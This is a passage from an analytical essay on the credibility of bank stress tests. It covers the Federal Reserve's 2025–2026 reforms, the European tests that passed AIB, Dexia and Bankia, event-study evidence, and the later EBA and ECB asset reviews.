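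By then the Federal Reserve's board had decided to change the test. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios for 2026. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the plan would also let the public comment on each year's scenarios and on any important change to the models.

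The board adopted the main changes almost a year later, on 29 September 2026, by a vote of six to one, with Barr against (Federal Reserve, 2026). The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Averaging will start in 2028, so that the calculation uses only models that have been through public comment. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

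That last change makes the test tougher in one respect, since a bank can no longer do well just because the Federal Reserve chose a market shock that happened to suit it. But the change would not have added rising rates to the main recession scenario.

#### The argument for openness

The majority's argument is partly about accountability. A stress test that sets capital requirements affects how much a bank can lend and pay its shareholders, so the bank has a reasonable claim to know how the Federal Reserve reached its figure. Michelle Bowman, the board member in charge of supervision, also argued that openness would assure the public that the test properly reflects the risks banks take. The banks' associations expect public comments to make the models more accurate and to help banks plan their capital.

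When supervisors publish the details of a stress test, outsiders can show where it was too lenient as well as where it was too harsh. Because the EBA published detailed tables in 2011, economists could show that Dexia's pass depended on low risk weights. Researchers can now examine the Federal Reserve's models for similar weaknesses much better than they could from the summaries it used to publish.

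The majority also wants requirements to change less from year to year. The Federal Reserve expects the revisions to cut this volatility by about 50% without materially affecting the overall level of capital. The reduction comes from averaging results over two years. Each year, the average changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one that drops out. If results vary at random around a steady level, the typical yearly change is therefore half what it would be without averaging.

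#### The argument about "illusory comfort"

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that the proposals would produce an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". He expected banks to object to whatever raised their requirements and to ignore places where the models underestimated risk. If the Federal Reserve accepts some of these objections each year and rarely hears that its models are too lenient, the test will gradually weaken even if every accepted objection is correct.

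Banks have a strong incentive to comment. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, lowering the capital requirement by 0.1 percentage points frees $1 billion. The bank can afford to pay specialists to look for such reductions. Each depositor or taxpayer who would benefit from a tougher test has far less at stake and is unlikely to read the models.

Barr also expected banks to tailor their business to the published test. Some had already done so in the late 2010s by buying hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. These hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. But they were short-term and would have been too expensive to renew in a real downturn. Gaming is therefore a real problem, but the old secrecy did not prevent it, and supervisors had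 to deal with the hedges separately.

Barr's most specific objection concerned the models that the Federal Reserve published in October 2025. New versions of the models for loan losses, trading losses and operational losses, such as those from fraud or lawsuits, would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, equivalent to about $115 billion of capital. The Fed said in its proposal that changes to its model of banks' income would largely cancel this effect. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely partly on the banking industry's own estimates, which banks would have an incentive to make rosier.

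The Federal Reserve's stress test does not model contagion, in which trouble at several large banks makes each of them worse off. Barr argued that supervisors should compensate with conservative estimates elsewhere in the test. But a bank can often show that one of these estimates is too harsh when considered alone. If the Federal Reserve then corrects it without adding contagion, the test as a whole becomes more lenient, even though the individual model is more accurate.

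The comparison with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is weaker. Their regulator left one model in place for years, whereas the Federal Reserve plans to seek comments every year and can still revise its models. The new procedure makes corrections slower and easier to contest, but even under the old one the Federal Reserve phased in important model changes over two years.

Barr had an early example of delay. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) extended the existing buffers until 2027 while it waited for public comments on its models. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this would freeze requirements at "outdated levels". The majority had a reason to wait, because it would have been odd to set new requirements with models it was about to change. But the extension meant that a bank's requirement no longer reflected its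 latest test.

Averaging two years of results creates a similar delay. Suppose a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 2 percentage points in one year to 4 in the next, and its planned dividends add another 0.5. Its buffer would be 4.5% under the old rule but 3.5% under the new one. If the results came in the opposite order, the new rule would give the higher buffer. Adriana Kugler, then a member of the board, voted for the April 2025 proposal but worried that old information about a bank would help determine its current requirement, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," according to Banking Dive.

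#### Separating the test from the requirement

As an alternative, Barr proposed setting the buffer through ordinary regulation rather than the test, at a level high enough to keep total capital from falling. The Federal Reserve could then change its models freely, run several scenarios and keep the details secret, because the results would no longer automatically determine how much capital a bank must hold. It would still publish each bank's results. Barr accepted that the buffers would fit individual banks less closely.

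This would give banks much less reason to lobby over the models and somewhat less reason to game them. It would also make a bad result easier to ignore, which was the weakness of the exploratory scenarios that the Federal Reserve added after SVB failed. Barr would let supervisors keep the power to impose higher requirements on individual banks in exceptional cases, but they would have to decide to use it, and SVB's supervisors had been slow to act. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the associations that sued, rejected the idea as poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

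It is too early to tell whether public comment has made the American test more lenient. The 2026 scenario went through the new process, and Barr considered the proposed version mild by past standards. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) calculates that the projected fall in banks' combined capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, the smallest since the buffer was introduced in 2020. But it attributes the smaller fall to higher projected income, helped by high long-term interest rates, and not to smaller losses. The test still counts only part of the losses that high rates cause on existing bonds and loans, and banks are unlikely to ask for a correction in their comments because it would raise their capital requirements.

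## How much a pass should change belief, and how much it did

The motives and habits that make supervisors lenient matter to outsiders because they affect how often a weak bank passes. Before a test, an investor has some idea of how likely a bank is to be weak. How far a pass should lower that estimate depends on how often weak banks pass and how often sound ones do. Bayes' rule combines these quantities:

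P(weak | pass) = P(pass | weak) × P(weak) / [P(pass | weak) × P(weak) + P(pass | sound) × P(sound)]

The left-hand side is the chance that a bank is weak, given that it has passed. In an invented case, 12 of 91 banks are weak and the other 79 are sound, so a bank picked at random has a 13.2% chance of being weak. Supervisors could give the banks either of two tests.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
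|---|---|---|
| Weak banks that fail | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Sound banks that fail | 2 of 79 | 10 of 79 |
| Banks that pass | 84 | 70 |
| Weak banks among the passes | 7 (8.3%) | 1 (1.4%) |
| Weak banks among the failures | 5 of 7 (71%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |

Under the lenient test, 58.3% of weak banks and 97.5% of sound ones pass. By the formula, the chance that a passing bank is weak is 0.583 × 0.132 / (0.583 × 0.132 + 0.975 × 0.868), or 8.3%. A lenient pass is still evidence of soundness, because it cuts the chance of weakness from 13.2% by a little over a third. A strict pass cuts it by almost nine-tenths. Assurance becomes false when the public treats a lenient pass as if it were a strict one.

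The strict test catches six more weak banks than the lenient one, but it also fails eight more sound banks, which then have to raise capital they do not need and may face a run. If all errors of the same type are equally harmful, the strict test is better only if missing a weak bank does more than one and a third times as much harm as failing a sound one. That is probably true of large banks in normal times, but it is less clear in a panic.

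CEBS also passed 84 of 91 banks in 2010. Critics took the high pass rate as a sign of leniency, but a perfect test would have passed 84 too if only seven of the banks had been weak. In the invented case, a lottery that failed seven banks at random would also have passed 84, and on average 13.2% of those would have been weak. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider needs evidence beyond the pass count, such as the severity of the scenario or an independent review of the loans.

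The margin of a pass also matters. Suppose that 20 of the 84 banks that passed the lenient test did so narrowly, and that five of the seven undetected weak banks are among them. A narrow pass then raises the chance that a bank is weak from 13.2% before the test to 25%. Only two of the 64 banks that passed comfortably, or 3%, are weak. AIB passed narrowly in 2010, with 6.5% against an average of 9.2% for all 91 banks, so a careful reader could have become more worried about AIB after the test.

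If a test omits a risk, banks exposed to that risk pass about as often as the others. The two pass rates in the formula are then about equal, so a pass barely changes the estimated chance of weakness. Dexia's comfortable pass, at 10.4%, should have made an investor less worried about loan losses but almost as worried as before about a funding run.

### Expectations and share prices in July 2010

Before the 2010 results, banking analysts expected five to ten banks to fail and thought the combined shortfall could reach €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. The number of failures was within that range, but the published shortfall was only €3.5 billion. The same report describes fears that the test had been far too soft.

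Irish bank shares nevertheless rose. The Irish Times reported that on Monday 26 July, the first day of European trading after the announcement, AIB gained as much as 5.4% and was up 3.7% shortly before 3pm, while Bank of Ireland was up 3.6%. The broad European share index was slightly down that morning, but Société Générale, Alpha Bank and Banco Popolare also rose by about 3%, so most of AIB's gain probably reflected relief about banks in general.

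Shareholders can welcome a lenient result without believing it. A supervisor who finds a large shortfall may force a bank to issue new shares at a low price, which reduces the value of existing shares. The July results showed AIB's shareholders that the bank would face no demand beyond the €7.4 billion the Irish regulator already wanted. Investors also valued the detailed disclosures, and a Dublin strategist told the newspaper that these let analysts make up their own minds. Shares in Deutsche Bank, one of six German banks that had not published the expected breakdown of their government bonds, fell by 1.3%.

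Economists use event studies to separate a reaction like this from ordinary market movements. They estimate how a bank's shares usually move with the market, and subtract the expected return from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its average return when the market is flat. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market rises by 1%, a bank whose shares rise by 4% has an abnormal return of 2.8%.

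For the 2010 test, *Short term stock market effects of the disclosure* (2012) found an average abnormal return of 4.68% on 26 July and 5.31% over the week. *Informational Value and Abnormal Stock Returns* (Gauer, 2023), a doctoral thesis on five European tests, measured 50 banks over the five trading days around the announcement. Their average abnormal return was 2.5% under a model that also allows for how small companies' shares and cheap shares usually behave, and 5.1% under the simpler formula above. Both studies found positive returns, but the size depends heavily on how one calculates the expected return.

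The 91-bank case gives a rough idea of what such a rise might mean. If a share is worth 100 in a sound bank and nothing in a weak one, a 13.2% chance that the bank is weak puts the share price at 86.8. A lenient pass raises the price to 91.7, a gain of 5.6%, and a strict pass raises it to 98.6, a gain of 13.5%. The measured gains, 2.5% to 5.3%, are closer to what a lenient pass would justify. This is only a plausibility check, since investors had anticipated many of the passes and shares in weak banks are rarely worthless. Still, it gives no reason to think that shareholders as a group treated the 2010 test as strict.

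The calculation also shows how event studies can mislead. A bank that fails the lenient test has a 71% chance of being weak, so its shares would fall by 67%. The modest gains at the 84 banks that pass and the large losses at the seven that fail cancel out exactly. If investors understand a test correctly, the average abnormal return across all the banks is zero, however informative the test is. An average rise means that the news was better than expected, and an average near zero can result from large movements in both directions. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, criticise standard event studies for this reason.

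### The American result of 2009

*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, by Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), covers the 18 listed banks among the 19 that American supervisors tested in 2009. The economists estimated each bank's normal returns from the year ending in June 2007, before the crisis, then measured abnormal returns over three-day periods around four announcements.

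The largest reaction came in late February, more than two months before the results. The Treasury published its terms for supplying capital, and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks because of the test. Shares in the nine banks later found to need capital rose by 24.6% on average, and shares in the other nine by 1.9%. Nobody outside government had seen any results, so investors must already have had a good idea which banks were weak.

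When supervisors published the results in May, shares in the banks with shortfalls rose again, by 12.8%, compared with 3.1% for the rest. In *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011), one of the three economists admits that they had expected the opposite. They explain the rise by the size of the total shortfall, which at $75 billion was well below the forecasts of $100 billion to $200 billion. To check this, they used each bank's rise in February as a measure of the shortfall investors expected. After they controlled for that expectation, banks with larger announced shortfalls had lower returns. Investors already knew which banks were short of capital, and they learned from the results how large each shortfall was.

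In both 2009 and 2010, the shortfall was smaller than forecast and bank shares rose. The American rise is better evidence that relief was justified, because supervisors had named ten banks, including some of the largest, and told them how much capital to raise. The cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt against default also fell 0.59 percentage points relative to the other banks, which suggests that creditors as well as shareholders were reassured.

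It is less certain how much of the calm came from the test itself. The study covers only 18 banks, and its authors worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. The February announcements, about what the government would do with weak banks, moved share prices about twice as much as the test results did.

### Europe in 2011

The reaction to the EBA's first test was much weaker. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as Information Producers*, examined the share prices of European banks around the test. Their sample had 96 banks, including some the EBA had not tested, according to Bianchi's *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work*, a summary from Resti's university. Gauer's review of earlier studies reports that the average abnormal return when the results came out was 0.8%, too small to distinguish from chance.

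Petrella and Resti nevertheless concluded that the test was informative, because banks' returns varied in line with the data the EBA had published. Investors responded both to the new detail about existing loans and to the measures of how each bank would fare in the simulated downturn, so publishing the loan detail alone would have told them less. They also had not anticipated the results.

Candelon and Sy (2014), in *What Matters Most in the Design of Stress Tests?*, compared the American and European tests from 2009 to 2013. The American test of 2009 had a large positive effect on bank shares, and the 2011 test was the only European one with a significantly negative effect. Gauer notes that Candelon and Sy's method was very similar to Petrella and Resti's, apart from the formula for expected returns. Gauer's own estimate for 51 banks was an average fall of 0.8%, which was again not statistically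 significant. The average effect was therefore probably close to zero, and its sign depends on the method.

Other market prices do not suggest much reassurance either. *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests* (Ellahie, 2012) compared tested banks with similar untested firms. After the 2011 results, the gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold the tested banks' securities narrowed moderately, a sign that some investors had less of an information advantage over others. But uncertainty about the banks' value, measured partly from the prices of share options, rose. Ellahie could not tell whether this came from imprecise results or from the worsening government debt crisis. JP Morgan analysts had already called the test's adverse scenario "relatively mild".

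### Who relied on the results

Professional investors were mildly relieved in 2010 and not noticeably reassured in 2011. The banks' lenders were even harder to persuade. Foreign institutions kept withdrawing money from the Irish banks after they passed in July 2010, and Dexia kept losing unsecured funding after it passed in 2011, though the lenders might have left faster without the tests.

The event studies track shares, bonds and default insurance, so they provide no evidence about depositors. Dexia's large deposit withdrawals came only around the start of October 2011, months after its American lenders had begun to leave. The pass may have reassured depositors, but the delay would make just as much sense if most of them had deposit insurance and had never heard of the test. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare deposits at banks that passed with deposits at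 similar untested banks.

Politicians repeated the good news. Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the euro area's finance ministers, said in 2010 that the tests had "obviously shown that the banking landscape is sufficiently robust". But a public statement shows only what a politician wants others to believe. The Irish Times reported that European finance ministers had haggled for weeks over the scope of that test, so they had ample opportunity to learn its limits. The Cour des comptes found that the tests made governments and the Commission more confident about Dexia. This is better evidence because it comes from a later audit, but it does not prove that anyone postponed a decision.

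The evidence on supervisors is mixed. Ireland's regulator did not relax its earlier demands after the July pass in the European test, and ten weeks later it revised the banks' capital needs. The pass may still have made the situation seem less urgent.

Dexia's pass had a more definite effect, because its high ratio exempted it from the follow-up that the EBA had requested for banks that passed narrowly. It is unclear whether the follow-up would have helped, since it focused on capital and Dexia was running out of cash.

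A firmer answer would require comparing how supervisors treated banks just above and just below the pass mark, since their true condition should have been similar. If supervisors acted quickly on the banks that narrowly failed but not on those that narrowly passed, the pass itself must have delayed action. But only seven banks failed the test in 2010 and eight in 2011, so this comparison could detect only a very large difference.

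### The case for telling creditors less

A lenient pass has so far looked like a poor substitute for a strict one, but some economists argue that vague or reassuring results can be better for everyone. Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner developed one version of this argument. Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon developed another, in which the best policy depends on how much money the government has for rescues.

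Suppose creditors withdraw from any of the 91 banks that they think has more than a 10% chance of being weak. Without a test, they put the chance at 13.2% for every bank, so they withdraw from all 91. If a perfect test identifies the 12 weak banks, they withdraw only from those 12. After the lenient test, they withdraw only from the seven banks that failed, because each of the other 84 has an 8.3% chance of being weak. Seven of those 84 are weak, but they survive because creditors cannot tell them from the 77 sound ones.

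The supervisor does not have to lie for this to work, because creditors can know exactly how lenient the test is and still choose to stay. The strict test does worse by this standard, since it sets off a run on 21 banks, ten of them sound. If the supervisor could identify every bank correctly, it could pass all 79 sound banks and up to eight weak ones without the chance that a passing bank is weak rising above 10%.

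This protection depends on several conditions, and the bank record gives reasons to doubt most of them. One condition is that not too many banks are weak. If 20 of the 91 were weak, the supervisor would have to fail at least 13 of them to keep the share of weak banks among the rest below the limit. A lenient test is therefore least able to prevent a run when the banking system is weakest.

Creditors must also be unable to identify the weak banks themselves. If they already know which seven passing banks are weak, they will leave those banks anyway. American investors had largely identified the weak banks by February 2009, and Dexia's lenders pulled out without waiting for an official failure.

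Ding, Guembel and Ozanne (2024), in *Market Information in Banking Supervision*, use a model to argue that the best stress test is "coarse and lenient". Speculators in the model have an incentive to find bad banks that passed by mistake, and creditors learn about these banks from the resulting share prices. Markets do not correct the mistake of failing a sound bank, so the supervisor should take more care to avoid it.

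This argument is coherent, but a supervisor cannot claim both its benefit and that of pooling for the same bank. Pooling protects a weak bank only as long as creditors cannot tell that it is weak, whereas Ding and colleagues rely on markets to expose it. Markets would also have to identify weak banks accurately, but by the market-based measure that flagged Dexia in 2011, 51 of 53 banks were short of capital.

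Preventing a run is useful only if the weak banks then recover or raise capital. If they keep lending to borrowers who cannot repay, the eventual losses grow. So even if the public does not know which banks are weak, someone has to know and make those banks act. Vague disclosure is easier to defend when supervisors have also run a strict test in private than when the published test is the only one. Ireland in July 2010 fits neither case well, because the regulator had already demanded more capital but was working from loss estimates that were too low. A government also has less need to be vague if it has a credible backstop.

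Finally, creditors have to trust that the supervisor passed no more weak banks than they think. They cannot check this, and a supervisor that has decided to pass seven weak banks will be tempted to pass a few more. Suppose creditors are 90% sure that seven of the 84 passing banks are weak, but think there is a 10% chance that the number is 20. The chance that any one bank is weak is then 9.9%, just low enough for them to stay. If one of the 84 that had seemed no riskier than the rest turns out to be weak, the chance that the number was 20 rises to 24%. Each remaining bank now has an 11% chance of being weak, and creditors run from all 83, even though as many as 77 of them are sound.

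## How supervisors lost credibility and tried to regain it

Ireland's rescue in November 2010 gave creditors a real example of a weak bank that had passed the European stress test. AIB and Bank of Ireland had both passed four months earlier. Prosser quickly extended the lesson to other banks in a British newspaper article, *The stress tests that meant nothing*. He wrote that the rescue hardly inspired confidence in the rest of the results or in CEBS, and that the exercise was now undermining trust in Europe's banks.

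Prosser also recalled that the two Irish banks had passed "with flying colours", but AIB had finished only half a percentage point above the pass mark. People who remembered only that AIB had passed had no reason to trust one pass more than another after it failed, although they could have used the tables to treat its failure as bad news mainly about other narrow passes.

### The reception of the 2011 test

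Three Irish banks passed the next European test in July 2011. The Irish Times' *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved* called the results largely a "non-event" and noted that two of the banks had passed a year earlier and then needed large bailouts. Irish Life & Permanent finished with a capital ratio of 20%, which the newspaper took as a sign of how much capital the Irish central bank had ordered the banks to add in March.

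The newspaper still saw value in stress tests. It trusted the Irish central bank's tougher March exercise more than the milder European test of the same banks. The March exercise had drawn on BlackRock's outside review of the loans.

Investors elsewhere were also unimpressed. Bank shares reacted more weakly than they had in 2010, which is consistent with a loss of trust. But the debt crisis was also much worse by then, so share prices cannot show how much of the weak reaction was due to Ireland.

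The EBA could blame its predecessor for passing the Irish banks, but the EBA itself had passed Dexia. The authority was nine months old when Dexia collapsed, and Enria soon conceded that its test had failed to reassure markets. In 2014 the European Court of Auditors listed other banks from the same test that had later needed public money.

| Bank | Core Tier 1 ratio in the 2011 adverse scenario | What followed |
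|---|---|---|
| Dexia | 10.4% | Break-up and state guarantees, October 2011 |
| SNS Bank (Netherlands) | 7.0% | Nationalised in early 2013 after property losses |
| Bankia (Spain) | 5.4% | Nationalised in May 2012; requested €19 billion |

Bankia revised its 2011 result from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion. The auditors pointed out that the test had not examined the quality of banks' assets. Five EBA employees and ten experts on loan from national authorities had checked the data for 91 banks in a four-month exercise.

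### How one failure discredits other passes

Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, model how a loss of trust can spread between banks even when they have no loans to each other and own unrelated assets. A regulator licenses bankers, some sound and some unsound. Depositors cannot tell them apart and do not know how well the regulator can. A good regulator picks a sound banker more often than not, while a bad one picks at random. When a bank fails, depositors use Bayes' rule to revise their belief that the regulator is good.

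Suppose that sound banks fail 5% of the time and unsound ones 40%, and that 90% of the banks a good regulator licenses are sound, compared with 50% for a bad regulator. A bank then has an 8.5% chance of failing if a good regulator licensed it, and a 22.5% chance if a bad one did. If depositors were 60% sure that their regulator was good, one bank failure lowers this to 36%. Their estimate of the chance that any other bank it licensed is sound drops from 74% to 64%, although nothing has happened to that bank. Depositors who require at least a 70% chance that their bank is sound will withdraw their money.

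A regulator with a better reputation can keep most of its credibility after the same failure. If depositors start out 90% sure of the regulator, they are still 77% sure afterward, and the chance that another bank is sound drops only from 86% to 81%. A new authority like the EBA does not start with that much trust. It had also inherited the national supervisors who checked the 2010 results, so outsiders had little reason to judge it afresh just because the name had changed.

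By the same rough arithmetic, each bank that survives raises depositors' belief a little, and six survivals bring it from 36% back to 60%. With more than 80 passing banks, that could happen within a year. But survival is informative only if the banks have faced serious trouble, because nearly all unsound banks also survive calm years. After a crisis, trust may therefore stay low until the next one, unless the supervisor visibly changes how it examines banks. Morrison and White do not model such a recovery, because their model has only two periods and the regulator's ability never changes.

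Morrison and White consider a regulator that discovers, through an audit, that it has licensed an unsound bank. Closing the bank limits the loss but reveals the mistake. A regulator with a strong reputation can withstand this. One with a middling reputation may do less harm by secretly keeping the bank open, if the news would drive depositors away from sound banks too. But depositors who expect such secrecy are less willing to trust banks in the first place. Morrison and White therefore favour compulsory openness where trust in the regulator is low. Europe after Dexia was closer to that situation than to the one in which they favour secrecy.

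Morrison and White's evidence is suggestive at best. Northern Rock, a British bank, suffered a run in 2007 after the Bank of England announced emergency support, while HBOS and RBS later received secret loans and did not suffer runs. But the announcement also told depositors that Northern Rock was short of cash, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the regulator's reputation from the effect of that news. A better test would be to check whether banks that share a supervisor get into trouble together more often than similar banks that don't. Morrison and White suggest this test but do not carry it out.

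### More capital, with bonds at market prices

Europe began by addressing the tests' treatment of government debt and their low pass mark. In October 2011 EU leaders agreed that large banks should reach a Core Tier 1 ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012, after valuing their government bonds at market prices. The EBA published the banks' final capital shortfalls on 8 December. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* (2011), the exercise covered 71 banks and used bond prices from the end of September.

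The European Banking Authority's capital exercise in late 2011 counted losses on government bonds at market prices and had no recession scenario. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100, and its government bonds are worth 2 less than its accounts say. Its capital ratio drops from 10% to 8%, so it needs 1 more in capital to reach the required 9%. In the July 2011 stress test, the same bank could have kept most of that loss out of its result by holding the bonds in its banking book.

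Dexia, which had a surplus of €7.9 billion in July, now had a shortfall of €6.3 billion. The higher ratio cannot explain the whole change, since Dexia would have cleared 9% in the July scenario with €2 billion to spare. Lower bond prices and losses in the intervening months must account for much of the rest. By December the number was largely symbolic, because the governments were already breaking up the group.

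The National Bank of Belgium wrote that the buffer was meant to reassure markets, not to cover losses on government bonds. The July test had also been meant to reassure, but its published shortfall was only €2.5 billion. The European Court of Auditors reported that this time 27 banks with shortfalls strengthened their capital position by €116 billion, and that the exercise as a whole raised banks' capital by more than €200 billion.

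The auditors concluded that the exercise helped restore confidence. That is plausible, but the ECB also gave banks about €1 trillion in three-year loans in December 2011 and February 2012, which relieved the funding shortage that had ruined Dexia. Nobody can say precisely which measure calmed creditors more. Neither involved checking the loans the banks had made, and Bankia collapsed before the June deadline.

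### Checking the loans in Spain, Slovenia and the euro area

Spain had an outside firm test its banks in 2012, as Ireland had done the year before. The consultancy Oliver Wyman tested 14 banking groups that made up about 90% of the Spanish system. It estimated that in the adverse scenario they would lose €270 billion on loans over three years and need close to €60 billion of capital. Five Spanish banks had failed the EBA's 2011 test, but the capital shortfall that test found across all of Europe was a small fraction of that €60 billion.

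Slovenia followed in late 2013. The EBA had found no shortfall at the country's two largest banks, Nova Ljubljanska banka and Nova Kreditna Banka Maribor. A new review combined a stress test with an independent check of the loans by consultants, accountants and property valuers. It led the government to put €1.55 billion into the first bank and €870 million into the second. Together, the two banks needed almost as much as the EBA had found missing at all 90 banks in 2011.

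Not all of the €2.4 billion was an error in the 2011 test, because more than two years had passed and Slovenia had gone through another recession. But the test was supposed to estimate what a recession would do to these banks, and it started from loan values that no outsider had checked.

The ECB used the same remedy on a much larger scale before it took over supervision of the euro area's biggest banks in November 2014. It ran an asset quality review, an independent check of whether loans are worth the value recorded in the accounts, at 130 banks, and used the corrected values as the starting point for a stress test. In October 2014 it announced that the banks had overvalued their assets by about €48 billion and that another €136 billion of loans and similar claims should have been classified as non-performing. Together, the review and the stress test showed that 25 banks were short of capital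 by a total of €25 billion. Twelve of them had already raised enough during 2014 to cover their shortfalls.

In Morrison and White's model, if skilled regulators are much better than unskilled ones at finding bad banks, exposing such a bank damages a regulator's reputation less than letting it fail, because finding it is partly a sign of competence. The ECB had a further advantage because it had not supervised these banks and was mostly exposing others' mistakes. National authorities that had approved the old loan values for years lacked this advantage.

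Danièle Nouy, the first head of the ECB's supervisory board, said in 2015 that the review and stress test had greatly improved the ECB's knowledge of the banks' finances. She was praising her own project, but her remark also implies that years of national supervision and three European tests had missed a lot. Some weaknesses persisted even after supervisors found them. The Italian bank Monte dei Paschi had the largest remaining shortfall in 2014 and raised new capital in 2015, yet it was again among the worst performers in 2016.

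### Results without pass or fail labels

In 2016 the EBA stopped labelling banks as having passed or failed, so a narrow result like AIB's could no longer be presented as passing with "flying colours". The change also let supervisors treat a bank's result as one consideration among several when they set its capital requirement.

The 2016 test had no pass mark, but outsiders promptly applied one. The Irish Times reported that AIB would end the test's scenario with a capital ratio of 4.3%, below the 5.5% that markets and regulators would typically expect, though it explained that this did not count as failing. The 4.3% assumed that new capital rules already applied in full. AIB responded that it was well capitalised and emphasised its ratio of 7.4% under the rules then being phased in.

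The larger problem was that the EBA did not publish each bank's capital requirement. Supervisors set part of the minimum bank by bank, so the same final capital ratio could be adequate for one bank and a breach for another. The European Court of Auditors checked the requirements of eight banks from the 2016 test and found that they would have breached their minimums in the adverse scenario. The EBA did not mention this in its report and concluded that the banking system was resilient.

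EBA staff had proposed publishing the requirements, but the Board of Supervisors refused. The EBA told the auditors that the law had not yet explicitly required banks to disclose them, and that new rules would change this. Still, readers no longer had the old label and did not have the number they needed to judge for themselves. In 2016, the board had also let one large bank depart from the common method, which benefited the bank, despite the concerns of EBA staff.

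### Banco Popular and the 2018 scenario

Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with large bad property loans, ended the 2016 adverse scenario with a fully phased-in ratio of about 6.6%. In June 2017, after heavy withdrawals, the ECB declared that it was failing or likely to fail. The EU's resolution authority, which deals with failing banks, sold it overnight to Santander for one euro.

The test had again measured capital at a bank that ran out of cash. According to the auditors, the EBA's board had not discussed whether to test banks' liquidity since 2011, the year Dexia collapsed. The ECB ran a separate liquidity stress test in 2019. Popular's failure did not start a general run on Spanish banks, which is some evidence that damage to a supervisor's reputation does not automatically spread to other banks. But Popular's depositors kept their money and could still use the bank under its new owner,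 so they had little reason to panic.

The auditors also found, without naming any bank, that a few banks had developed capital gaps in ordinary economic conditions soon after a test. Even the test's baseline scenario had not shown them. The EBA was still relying on the starting figures the banks supplied. The large asset quality review of 2014 had been a one-off, and later European tests did not automatically repeat it.

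In 2019 the auditors examined the severity of the 2018 scenario. The EBA had presented it as the toughest so far because output ended 8.3% below the forecast. But the scenario's designers had nearly finished it in November 2017, and the forecast improved a month later. Because they had defined the scenario by its distance from the forecast, the better forecast made the simulated recession milder in absolute terms.

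In the adverse scenario, output fell less from peak to trough than it had in the financial crisis and its aftermath in 23 of the 28 member states. Unemployment rose less in 20 of them. In Greece, Spain and Cyprus it even fell. Polish output fell by only 0.2%, and Polish banks had by far the smallest capital losses.

The auditors report that national authorities argued over their own countries' scenarios, with some asking for a harsher shock and others for a smaller fall in output. Late in the process, the EBA insisted that output should fall at least slightly in every country, which made the scenario tougher for 11 of them. Some task force members objected.

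The crisis is a debatable benchmark, because a country that has just lost a quarter of its output will not necessarily face another fall of that size, and a scenario should be plausible as well as severe. The 2018 scenario also had euro-area output falling about as far as in the Federal Reserve's harshest scenario and further than in the Bank of England's. The auditors' criticism is stronger for unemployment, interest rates and property prices, where the European scenario was milder than comparable ones. It is strongest for the choice of banks, because the sample had shrunk from 90 banks in 2011 to 48 and had none from the five countries, including Slovenia, where about 10% or more of loans were non-performing. The EBA answered that choosing banks by their known weaknesses could miss new weaknesses, and that the ECB had tested most of the missing banks separately. The ECB published those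 results only as totals, except for the Greek banks.

### A calm reception in 2025

The European Banking Authority's latest stress test, published on 1 August 2025, covered 64 banks with 75% of the EU's banking assets (EBA, 2025). In a scenario of geopolitical conflict, higher tariffs and disrupted supply, the banks lost €547 billion. Their combined capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points and ended above 12%, and the authority announced that they "remain resilient". The ratio fell less than in the 2023 test, although the scenario was about as severe, and high income absorbed part of the losses.

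The European Banking Federation, which lobbies for banks, predictably welcomed the 2025 results in *EBA stress test results confirm strength of EU banking sector* (2025). The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *2025 EBA Stress Test* (2025) found no surprises and attributed the better results to higher interest income, higher profits and lower credit risk at the start. These are reasonable grounds for expecting good results, but investors learn little from a test whose results surprise nobody.

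In June, EBA (2026) proposed asking banks for much less data in the next European test, in 2027, and including climate risk for the first time. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues draft methodology and templates for 2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026) puts the cut at 55% of data points, mainly because the EBA will take more information from banks' regular reports to supervisors. The cut may be harmless, since asking for the same number twice adds nothing to a test's credibility. But detailed publication let outsiders find the weakness in Dexia's pass, and it would be a loss if the new templates led the EBA to publish less. The draft does not cover how supervisors will check the banks' figures, which has been a weak point since 2010.

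### How lasting the damage was

The 2010 and 2011 stress test results never regained credibility. A year after Irish banks passed the 2010 test, a newspaper introduced the next test by recalling those passes, and in 2014 the EU's auditors still cited Dexia and Bankia as examples of what the 2011 test had missed. A bank's later failure can permanently discredit a published result, because the supervisor cannot go back and run the test properly.

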